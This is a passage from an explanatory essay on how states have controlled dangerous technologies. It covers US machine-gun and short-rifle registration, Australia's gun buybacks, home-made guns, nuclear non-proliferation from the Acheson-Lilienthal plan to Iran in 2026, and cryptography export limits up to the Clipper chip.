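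The original bill also covered pistols and revolvers. Its drafters added short rifles because an owner could otherwise saw down a rifle to evade the handgun limits. Congress then dropped the handguns but kept the short-rifle rule. For the next 90 years, an American could buy a pistol without federal registration but needed government approval for a rifle with a 15-inch barrel, although a pistol is easier to hide. Grades set by political bargaining may not match very closely how dangerous each weapon is.

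Congress used a tax because its power to tax was clear, while its power to ban guns was doubtful. Williams (2026), in *Threat to American Freedom*, argues that the tax was a disguised ban, meant as a first step towards registering every gun in the country. The tax was high enough to put buyers off. In many cases it exceeded the price of the gun, according to the reference entry *National Firearms Act of 1934*.

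But Congress wrote $200 into the law and never linked it to prices. By 2023 it would have taken about $4,555 to match what $200 was worth in 1934, an increase of nearly 23 times. Put the other way round, someone who paid the tax in 2023 gave up what less than $9 would have bought in 1934:

200 ÷ (4,555 ÷ 200) ≈ $8.80

Prices rose by about 3.6% a year on average over those 89 years. At that rate, a fixed sum loses half its value every 20 years. Inflation thus turned a near-ban into a modest fee without Congress having to vote for the change.

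In 1986 Congress barred civilians from acquiring machine guns that had not been lawfully held before 19 May of that year, according to the history of the Act by the ATF, the federal firearms agency. This closed the registry to new guns. About 176,000 registered machine guns remain available to private buyers and commonly sell for tens of thousands of dollars. The cap on numbers has remained effective because, unlike a fixed tax, it does not weaken as prices rise.

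### Registered machine guns in crime

Lawfully registered machine guns hardly ever appear in known crimes. Gun-rights writers usually cite one or two murders committed with them since 1934. In the clearest case, a police officer in Dayton, Ohio, used his own registered gun to kill an informant in 1988.

That count comes from searches of news and court reports rather than a national database, so it could miss cases. Police records often don't show whether a machine gun was registered, and many guns used in crimes are never found. Still, it would take very many missed cases to make registered machine guns a significant part of American gun crime.

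It is harder to say why they are so rare in crime. Registration identifies the owner, and the approval process screens out people with criminal records. But the price alone would discourage most robbers, and collectors who spend that much on a gun are unlikely to have been dangerous in the first place.

Criminals can also get automatic fire without going through the registry, by using small illegal devices that convert ordinary pistols. The ATF counted 814 recovered devices in 2012–16 and 5,454 in 2017–21. The registry has been very effective at keeping registered guns out of crime, but it could not stop these cheaper substitutes from spreading.

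### How a tax of zero ended most of the registry

In 2025 Congress cut the tax to zero for silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and "any other weapons". The change took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Federal Register. The tax on machine guns and destructive devices stayed at $200. Congress kept the registration rules for all of these items.

Gun-rights groups and several states argued in court that Congress had justified registration as a way of collecting a tax, so registration had no constitutional basis without one. Judge James Wesley Hendrix, in Texas, agreed on 5 August 2026. Diaz (2026), in *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision*, quotes his finding that the rules could no longer rest on the taxing power, as they had "for nearly 90 years".

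The judge gave the government seven days to file an emergency appeal. The government did not file one, and the order took effect on 13 August (White, 2026, *Texas court order kicks in striking federal rules on silencers*). The order covered only the parties to the case. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Daines (2026), members of Congress urged the Justice Department not to appeal and to apply the ruling to the whole country.

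On 9 October the department did so, and stopped enforcing registration for these weapons nationwide. Durkin Richer (2026) reports in *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* that buyers must still pass the standard background check, and that machine guns and destructive devices still need registration. About 15 states also have laws that require people to go through the federal process.

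Inflation had cut the tax's real value by more than 95% without weakening its legal standing. Even a one-dollar tax would probably have removed the challengers' main argument. The case had little to do with whether registration prevented crime.

The Act had survived a serious legal defect before. In 1968 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not punish people for failing to register guns they held illegally, because registering would have meant confessing to a crime. Congress rewrote the law that same year, and the Court accepted the new version in 1971. In 2026 the government did not want to repair the law. A middle position can last a long time on an odd legal basis if the people in charge still want to keep it when that basis fails.

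### Australia after 1996

Australia's system is much stricter, and its politicians created it much faster. On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks the federal government and the states had agreed on common rules. Gun owners would need a licence and a "genuine reason" to own a gun, such as farming, hunting or target shooting, but not self-defence. They would also have to register every gun and get a separate permit for each one they bought, after a waiting period.

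The permits are graded. Farmers and sport shooters can get ordinary rifles and shotguns fairly easily. Handguns are harder to get, and rapid-firing rifles and shotguns are available almost only to some farmers, professional pest controllers and officials.

Many Australians already owned guns that the new rules banned, so the government bought them. It collected about 650,000 in 1996 and 1997, perhaps a fifth of all the guns in the country, and paid for them with a small, temporary increase in an income tax.

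Researchers still disagree about how many lives this saved. The economists Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill (2010) compared states to see whether gun deaths fell most where people handed in the most guns. They found that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80%, with no significant rise in suicides by other means. Their estimate for gun murders was about as large but much less certain, because Australia had few gun murders to begin with.

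Jeanine Baker and Samara McPhedran (2007), who both had links to shooting organisations, projected the trends from before 1996 forward and compared them with later deaths. Gun suicides fell below the projected trend, but gun murders did not. Wang-Sheng Lee and Sandy Suardi (2010) looked for a sudden break in the figures around the time of the reform and found little sign of one, though their test is likely to miss a gradual effect.

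Simon Chapman, Philip Alpers and Michael Jones (2016) found that gun deaths in Australia were falling by 3% a year before the 1996 reform and by nearly 5% a year afterwards. But suicides and murders without guns also began to fall faster, so something else was probably saving lives at the same time, which makes the reform's effect hard to measure. They also counted 13 shootings that killed at least five victims in the 18 years up to 1996, and none in the following 20. The difference is large, but such attacks are rare enough that some of it could be luck.

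Together, the studies give fairly good evidence that the reform reduced gun suicides, weaker evidence on mass shootings, and very little on ordinary murders.

The number of guns in Australia later rose again. By 2025 Australians had more than four million registered guns, more than most estimates for the period before the buyback, although the population had also grown by about half. Most of the new guns were of types that the rules allowed. The buyback removed a particular kind of gun, and the permit system has kept that kind scarce, but most states did not limit how many permitted guns one person could own.

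On 14 December 2025 two gunmen, a father and son, killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. The father had a licence and six registered guns. Australia's domestic intelligence agency had looked into the son's associates in 2019, but the father, who lived with him, still got his licence. A licensing office can check an applicant's record and still know much less about his household than neighbours in a Tokugawa village would have known.

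Ten days later the parliament of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, limited most owners to four guns, and farmers and sport shooters to ten. It also made owners renew their licences every two years instead of every five. In January 2026 the federal parliament approved another national buyback, tighter import rules and wider use of intelligence in background checks. Australia has now twice tightened its system within weeks of a massacre, and in the years between, the number of guns grew with little political attention.

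### Guns made at home

All these systems depend on guns coming from a factory or a shop, where the state can require a serial number and a background check. People who make guns at home avoid both.

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, published files for a mostly plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The US State Department then ordered the group to take them down, citing export rules, but copies were already circulating on file-sharing sites. Years of lawsuits over whether the group could republish the files did not remove those copies. In New South Wales, by contrast, possessing such files without authority has been a crime since 2015.

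For years, buying a kit of parts and finishing the gun at home was easier than printing one, though printed guns attracted the most attention. Sellers argued that a kit was not yet a gun, so they needed no licence and did not have to check their customers. American police sent about 1,600 home-made guns to the ATF for tracing in 2017, more than 19,000 in 2021 and 27,490 in 2023. A traced gun has not necessarily been used in a crime. Part of the rise reflects police learning to recognise and report these guns, but better reporting is unlikely to explain all of a seventeenfold increase in six years.

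In 2022 the ATF issued a rule that treated many kits as guns. The Supreme Court upheld it in March 2025 by seven votes to two, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. Sellers of those kits must now have a licence, put serial numbers on the main parts and run background checks. The ruling lets the government control kits through their sellers again. It does much less to control printed guns, because the file may be free and the other materials have many ordinary uses.

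In 2022 a man assassinated Shinzo Abe, a former prime minister of Japan, with a home-made gun. Japan has some of the strictest gun laws in the world, but its controls on gun shops could not stop him because he did not need to buy a gun. Gun killings in Japan were nevertheless extremely rare before the assassination and remained so afterwards. Making a gun takes time and effort and carries some risk of injury, and most people who might misuse a gun on impulse will not go to the trouble. Controls on gun shops therefore still prevent a good deal of harm, but they are least effective against a patient and determined attacker.

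### Whether an armed people checks the state

Some Americans see an armed population as a safeguard against tyranny. James Madison made a version of this argument in 1788, when he wrote that a federal army would face a much larger militia of armed citizens led by their state governments. People who hold this view object to gun registration because they think a register would give a future dictator a list of whom to disarm. Their view also explains why gun-rights groups fight rules that require only some paperwork and a wait.

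This argument deserves to be taken seriously because governments have killed far more people than private criminals have, and have often disarmed their victims first. Private guns can also protect people whom the state refuses to protect. In the 1960s armed Black groups in Louisiana guarded civil rights workers from the Ku Klux Klan when the local police would not.

But people with private guns can also destroy a free government. In 1898, armed white supremacists in Wilmington, North Carolina, overthrew the elected city government and killed many Black residents. Guns also do not guarantee success against a determined state. In the Amakusa uprising, the shogun's army of about 120,000 struggled against peasants who were practised shots, but it won and killed most of an estimated 37,000 rebels and family members. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared campaigns against governments between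 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the mainly nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Violent movements may have faced harsher governments, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that guns seldom decide the outcome.

The harm from wide ownership is much easier to measure. Guns killed 46,728 people in the United States in 2023, about 27,300 of them by suicide. David Studdert and colleagues (2020) followed 26 million adults in California for up to 12 years. Men who owned handguns were more than three times as likely to die by suicide as men who did not, and women who owned them were about seven times as likely as women who did not. Part of the difference arises because some people buy a gun already intending to kill themselves, but the risk stayed higher for years after the purchase.

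The two sides would have to agree on whether wide gun ownership prevents enough deaths from dictatorship to outweigh the deaths it causes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that wide ownership causes 20,000 deaths a year that stricter laws would prevent, and that a dictatorship would kill five million people. Then wide ownership saves lives overall only if it lowers the chance of dictatorship each year by more than 0.4 percentage points (20,000 ÷ 5,000,000), which means preventing more than one such dictatorship every 250 years on average. The United States has existed for only about that long, so its history is too short to show whether private guns have had an effect of that size. Australia, Britain and postwar Japan have combined strict gun laws with decades of stable democracy, which is some evidence that the effect is smaller.

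## Nuclear technology: few weapons states and inspected civilian use

No private group has built a nuclear weapon, though a determined person can make a gun at home. The main obstacle is getting *fissile material*, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice this means highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither occurs naturally in usable form. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the fissile kind, uranium-235, and raising that share, called enrichment, takes an industrial plant. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and separating it from used fuel takes a different kind of plant.

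The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, spent far more on producing fissile material than on designing the bombs. Stephen Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998) puts the project's cost at about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. The sites that produced fissile material accounted for 84% of this, and Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for 4%.

Keeping bomb designs secret was a weaker barrier. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed account of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union needed four years to find uranium, build a reactor and test a copy. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and they produced a credible design in under three years.

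Fissile material is therefore the choke point, and some proposals for AI treat advanced chips the same way. Its production used to be very easy to watch. One wartime enrichment plant in Tennessee was the largest building in the world. Modern plants are far smaller, and Iran put one inside a mountain. In 2010 North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a finished enrichment plant at a site that foreign satellites had been photographing for years.

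### The plan for international ownership

In early 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs, and its scientists warned that this would not last. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, asked what could replace the monopoly. Its advisers, led in practice by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, rejected letting countries build what they liked under inspection, because a country with its own enrichment plant would already be most of the way to a bomb and inspectors would have to guess its intentions.

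The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and every dangerous nuclear plant. Countries could run only safer facilities, such as small research reactors. Any nationally owned enrichment plant would break the rules, so an inspector who found one would not need to work out what it was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, other countries would still have some on theirs.

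President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added a requirement that violators be punished and that no great power be able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones, then settle the controls later. A UN commission approved the American version in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

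According to research Hatz cites, the Soviet Union refused because it believed the plan would cement American dominance. This was easy to believe because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own work while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans tested two in the Pacific that July, during the talks. Other explanations in the work Hatz reviews include sovereignty concerns, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

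A fairer sequence would have removed the best Soviet objection, but it probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and his country barely admitted foreign visitors.

The United States also lost Britain as a partner because of its secrecy. British scientists had helped build the first bombs, but in 1946 Congress barred sharing nuclear information even with allies. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

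### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

After the United States lost its nuclear monopoly, Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace offer of 1953 changed its policy from withholding nuclear technology to sharing the civilian part. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was to promote civilian use and check that nobody diverted the technology to weapons. The United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. Iran received a reactor in 1967, along with weapons-grade uranium to run it.

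Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to begin weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. Some may have sought the help because they already wanted a bomb, so the help probably explains only part of the link.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to inspection of their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

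Hatz cites an argument that this treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an interest in limiting the number of nuclear-armed states. It also required far less of them than Baruch's plan, because they kept their bombs.

Inspectors compare a government's records of its declared nuclear material with what they can count and weigh, then leave seals and cameras behind. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had secretly run a large undeclared weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a stronger but voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and test for traces of uranium.

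### How an inspected state can stop just short

The treaty let countries run their own enrichment plants, which Oppenheimer's group had warned against. The same kind of plant makes reactor fuel and weapons material, and enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Natural uranium has about seven atoms of uranium-235 for every 993 other uranium atoms, and enrichment removes most of the others.

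| Share of uranium-235 | Typical use | Other atoms left for every seven of uranium-235 | Share of the work towards weapons-grade already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 993 | None |
| 4% | Power stations | 168 | About 75% |
| 20% | Some research reactors | 28 | About 90% |
| 60% | Almost no civilian use | 5 | About 99% |
| 90% | Weapons | 1 | 100% |

The last column gives commonly published estimates. On these figures, a country that makes its own fuel for power stations has done about three quarters of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade without breaking any rule. Uranium enriched to 60% is still not weapons-grade, but very little work remains. Even if inspectors detect the final step promptly, other governments may have only days or weeks to react.

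A country with this option will not necessarily use it. Japan enriches uranium and owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. That is enough for thousands of bombs. Few governments worry much about it, because Japan admits inspectors, has an American security guarantee and has a public that largely opposes nuclear weapons. The treaty also permits this capability in countries where it causes alarm.

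### India, the Khan network and North Korea

India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, used plutonium made in a research reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The Canadian contract did not provide for inspections to verify the promise. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not violate it.

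The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common limits on what its members would sell. In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India from its main rule. India could then buy reactors and fuel while keeping its bombs, although this access was supposed to be a benefit for countries that gave up bombs under the treaty.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, found a way around the suppliers' controls. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and a list of the firms that made their parts. Pakistan used the designs and the list to build its enrichment programme, and it tested bombs in 1998.

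From the late 1980s Khan also sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, through middlemen and workshops in several countries. Export officials saw separate orders for ordinary-looking parts. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a ship bound for Libya diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. Libya gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in early 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. The UN Security Council then required every country to outlaw such trade by private parties, which the treaty largely didn't cover because it was an agreement between states.

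Building an enrichment plant remained hard even with the network's help. Libya bought thousands of parts and a bomb design but never got a plant working, while Iran, which had many more engineers, did.

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. When inspections began in 1992, the IAEA's measurements suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 but suspended it one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. It froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the United States, in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, until the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme and the deal collapsed. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003, claiming that only one day of its 1993 notice period remained, and tested a bomb in 2006.

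A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave without the Security Council's approval by giving three months' notice and explaining what extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) notes that some UN documents still treat North Korea's formal status as uncertain. That uncertainty has had no effect on its arsenal, which is now probably around 50 warheads.

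### Iran after the bombing

Iran ratified the treaty in 1970 and became one of Khan's customers in 1987. It kept its main enrichment plant secret until an exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002. Western officials suspect that Iran had a weapons programme until 2003, which Iran denies.

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to cap uranium enrichment at 3.67%, give up nearly all its enriched uranium and accept closer inspection. In return, the other powers lifted many sanctions. By American estimates, the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. Critics objected that the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years and that Iran would keep its enrichment plants. Inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was complying with the limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in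 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021.

By late 2024 Iran could have enriched enough uranium for one weapon in two weeks or less, according to USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*. Building a warhead and fitting it to a missile would have taken several months to more than a year. The treaty's design allowed Iran to get this close, as long as it stopped short of a weapon.

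On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-member board found that Iran was violating its inspection agreement. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, as Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

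Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. UN sanctions returned in September 2025. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that in November the board demanded information about the uranium and Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June, American officials read journalists a draft memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions, as the Associated Press reported in *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). By September the two sides were exchanging strikes again.

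On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, with 23 members voting in favour. The board had repeatedly delayed this for more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate, according to a joint statement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The Associated Press explained in *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) that new penalties are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them. Iran's ambassador argued that inspections were impossible during a war. On 4 December Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop* that no direct talks were planned, mainly because Iran was insisting on preconditions.

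When the bombing began, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, has said that this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to make them. The IAEA believes that much of the uranium is in tunnels at Isfahan but cannot check. In November the agency admitted that it did not know exactly where the new plant was or whether the plant held any nuclear material.

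The bombing destroyed Iranian centrifuges, which surely set back any large-scale enrichment. But outsiders also lost most of their knowledge of the programme, and a country with uranium already enriched to 60% needs only a small plant to bring it to weapons grade. Whether Iran is now further from a bomb depends on how many centrifuges it still has and whether it can reach the uranium. The 2015 agreement kept the programme small and open to inspection for as long as both sides observed it.

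Members of Iran's parliament keep proposing to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Analysts who spoke to DW think the threat is more useful to Iran than leaving would be. The treaty requires three months' notice, which would give Israel and the United States time to strike before the withdrawal took effect, and leaving could endanger Russian help with Iran's nuclear power station. By staying in the treaty but refusing inspection, Iran can keep other countries uncertain about its nuclear programme.

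### Why nine states and not twenty-five

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Today nine states have them: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia. By most counts, about thirty states have considered a weapons programme at some point, which means that many stopped or failed before building a bomb.

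The Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves some of the credit for how few states have nuclear weapons. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) found that members were much less likely to pursue them, even after adjusting for the fact that uninterested states join most readily. Such adjustments are never complete, because nobody can observe how much a government wants a bomb. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all ran weapons programmes while they were members. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry and agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities in 1991, before either had joined.

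Alliances explain why several of the richest countries did not build nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could all have afforded a bomb, but they had American protection. Britain and France had it too, yet built their own weapons. President de Gaulle doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to save French ones.

An alliance also lets the protector threaten to withdraw its support. In 1975 and 1976 American officials warned South Korea that buying a French plant for separating plutonium would put the whole relationship at risk, and South Korea cancelled the purchase. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argued that the threat of American sanctions works mainly on states that depend on the United States. Those states usually give in early or never start a weapons program, so governments end up imposing sanctions on the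 most stubborn states, which makes sanctions look ineffective.

Military force has a more doubtful record. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. *Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that Iraq's nuclear effort had been drifting before the attack, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a determined and secret programme.

The bomb is also hard to build for reasons other than money. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), Jacques Hymans counted seven countries that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of ten that began later, only three had succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Hymans blames rulers who bullied their scientists and replaced competent managers with loyal ones. Export controls and the need for secrecy probably slowed the later projects too. Pakistan and North Korea built bombs while poor,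 so cost alone stops few determined governments.

Norms are the hardest explanation to test. Sweden had the skill to build a bomb and abandoned the idea in the 1960s amid strong public opposition, but it also expected some American help in a war. In South Korea, around 70% of people have told pollsters in recent years that they want the country to have its own nuclear weapons, so public dislike of the bomb cannot be what restrains the government.

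American protection and pressure probably did the most to keep rich allies from building nuclear weapons, and technical difficulty did the most to stop weaker states that tried. The treaty reinforced both by giving inspectors the right to look and other governments legal grounds to act on what they found. If this is right, American allies that stop trusting American protection could build nuclear weapons even while the treaty remains in force.

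### The cost of leaving the bomb with a few

Limiting nuclear weapons to a few states has not made them safe. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In 1979 American warning centres reported a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the live system. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system showed five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm.

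The absence of a nuclear war since 1945 is only weak evidence that the risk has been low. If the chance of one had been 1% every year, the world would still have had about a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without one (0.99^80). The record rules out a very high yearly risk, but it is consistent with both a small risk and one that most people would find unacceptable.

States without the bomb bear this risk too, and many feel that the five have not kept their side of the bargain. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but all five still have theirs and are modernising them. India's foreign policy adviser Jaswant Singh called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

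The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a conference to review it about every five years. In May 2026 the conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The immediate cause was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn the attacks on its facilities. American objections had prevented agreement in 2015 and Russian objections did so in 2022, so nuclear powers have blocked agreement at least as often as Iran has.

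The five also worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deleted passages included criticism of growing arsenals, language on never using nuclear weapons first, and a call for a successor to the last US-Russian arms treaty. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both this resistance and the Iran war for the failure. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers that they were wrong to assume others would keep their promises regardless. She added that the treaty's legal obligations remain in force.

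New START, the last US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads until it expired in February 2026. Russia offered to observe the limits for another year, and at the conference Russia and China complained that the United States had passed up the chance to negotiate a replacement. The United States wants talks that include China, whose arsenal is much smaller but growing fast. China's delegate called this an attempt to shift responsibility away from the country with the largest arsenal and said China was not interested.

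## Cryptography: export limits, key escrow and the spread of strong encryption

A state can slow the spread of nuclear weapons by guarding uranium and plutonium, but encryption requires only a computer and mathematics found in any university library. Governments that wanted to limit it therefore had to control the products, the keys or the publications. The United States tried all of these between the 1970s and 2000, and abandoned most of these controls.

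Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, stored as a string of ones and zeros called bits. If the cipher is good, an eavesdropper has no better method than to try every possible key. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work while adding almost none for the user. Long keys protect only against this kind of search, though. Weaknesses in the mathematics, such as those that AI models found in December 2026, can let an attacker skip it.

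### How states lost their near-monopoly

Until the 1970s, governments employed nearly everyone who understood modern ciphers. In the United States, most experts worked in secret at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. American law also classed encryption devices as munitions.

Some governments also supplied the cipher machines their rivals used. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, and rigged many of the machines so they could read the messages. The CIA kept the firm until 2018. The hidden weakness lasted much longer than any limit the United States imposed openly, because most customers never knew about it.

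Older ciphers required both sides to have the same secret key, which someone had to deliver. This helped states, because an army could send couriers but a shop could not send one to every customer. *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, removed the need for couriers by showing how two strangers can agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap.

A toy version of their method uses two public numbers, 23 and 5. One person secretly picks 7 and the other picks 3. Each raises 5 to the power of the secret number, divides by 23 and sends the other the remainder:

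5^7 leaves 17, and 5^3 leaves 10

Each then raises the number received to the power of their own secret and again takes the remainder:

10^7 leaves 14, and 17^3 leaves 14

They now share the number 14, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper who has seen 23, 5, 17 and 10 would have to work back to one of the secrets. This is easy with such small numbers but takes impossibly long with numbers of many hundreds of digits. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, which gives each person a public key for locking messages and a private one for opening them. RSA relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors.

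James Ellis proposed public-key encryption in 1970 at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, and two colleagues had found working versions by 1974. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997, but this did not stop outsiders from later making the same discovery.

The NSA tried to slow the publication of cryptography research. In 1977 one of its employees warned the main American engineering society that papers on cryptography might break the export laws. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but lifted it within months after protests. The NSA then settled for asking researchers to submit papers for review before publication, and many did. The arrangement was voluntary and did not cover researchers abroad, so it could not keep the research secret.

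### Weak keys by design

The American government wanted banks and companies to have some encryption. In 1977 it adopted the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, a cipher designed at IBM with a 56-bit key. According to an internal NSA history, later declassified, the agency pressed IBM for a 48-bit key and compromised on 56. The NSA also helped to strengthen the cipher against a method of attack that outsiders discovered only around 1990. DES was therefore very hard to break by mathematical analysis, but someone with a big enough budget could break it by trying every key. Diffie and Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could do this in about a day.

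From 1992, American companies could easily get permission to export mass-market software if its keys had no more than 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a 128-bit version at home and a 40-bit version abroad. DES keys were 16 bits longer than the export limit, so DES had 2^16, or 65,536, times as many possible keys.

In the late 1990s volunteers set out to show publicly how weak these keys were, and RSA Data Security, a company that sold encryption, offered prizes for breaking them. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 idle university workstations. That June a group called DESCHALL found a 56-bit DES key after 96 days. The group used the spare time of tens of thousands of computers across the internet, about 14,000 on the busiest days, and bought no special equipment.

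In June 1998 a senior Justice Department official cited those 14,000 computers as evidence that police could not break DES. The next month the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke DES in 56 hours with a single machine that had cost less than $250,000 to design and build. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, the speed used in the calculation below.

| Key length | Number of keys | Time for the 1998 machine to try them all |
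|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2^40, about 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 2^56, about 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

The last figure is about nine billion times the age of the universe, so even a billion such machines would need about nine times the age of the universe to finish the search. A key length that only governments can break will therefore stay that way only briefly, if at all. In 1977 probably only governments could break DES, but computers kept getting cheaper while the standard stayed the same, and by 1998 a charity could afford to break it. Inflation similarly weakened the fixed $200 tax on American machine guns, but DES became unsafe for all its users at once.

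### The Clipper chip and the state's spare key

By the early 1990s the NSA and the FBI could see that strong encryption would reach ordinary telephones. In April 1993 the White House announced *key escrow* as an alternative to weak keys. Under this scheme, the public would get a strong cipher and the government would keep copies of the keys.

The NSA built its cipher, Skipjack, into a tamper-resistant microchip called Clipper. Skipjack used 80-bit keys, which gave it about 17 million times as many possible keys as DES. Each chip had its own permanent key. The government split a copy of that key in two and gave one half to the Treasury and the other to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so that neither agency could eavesdrop alone.

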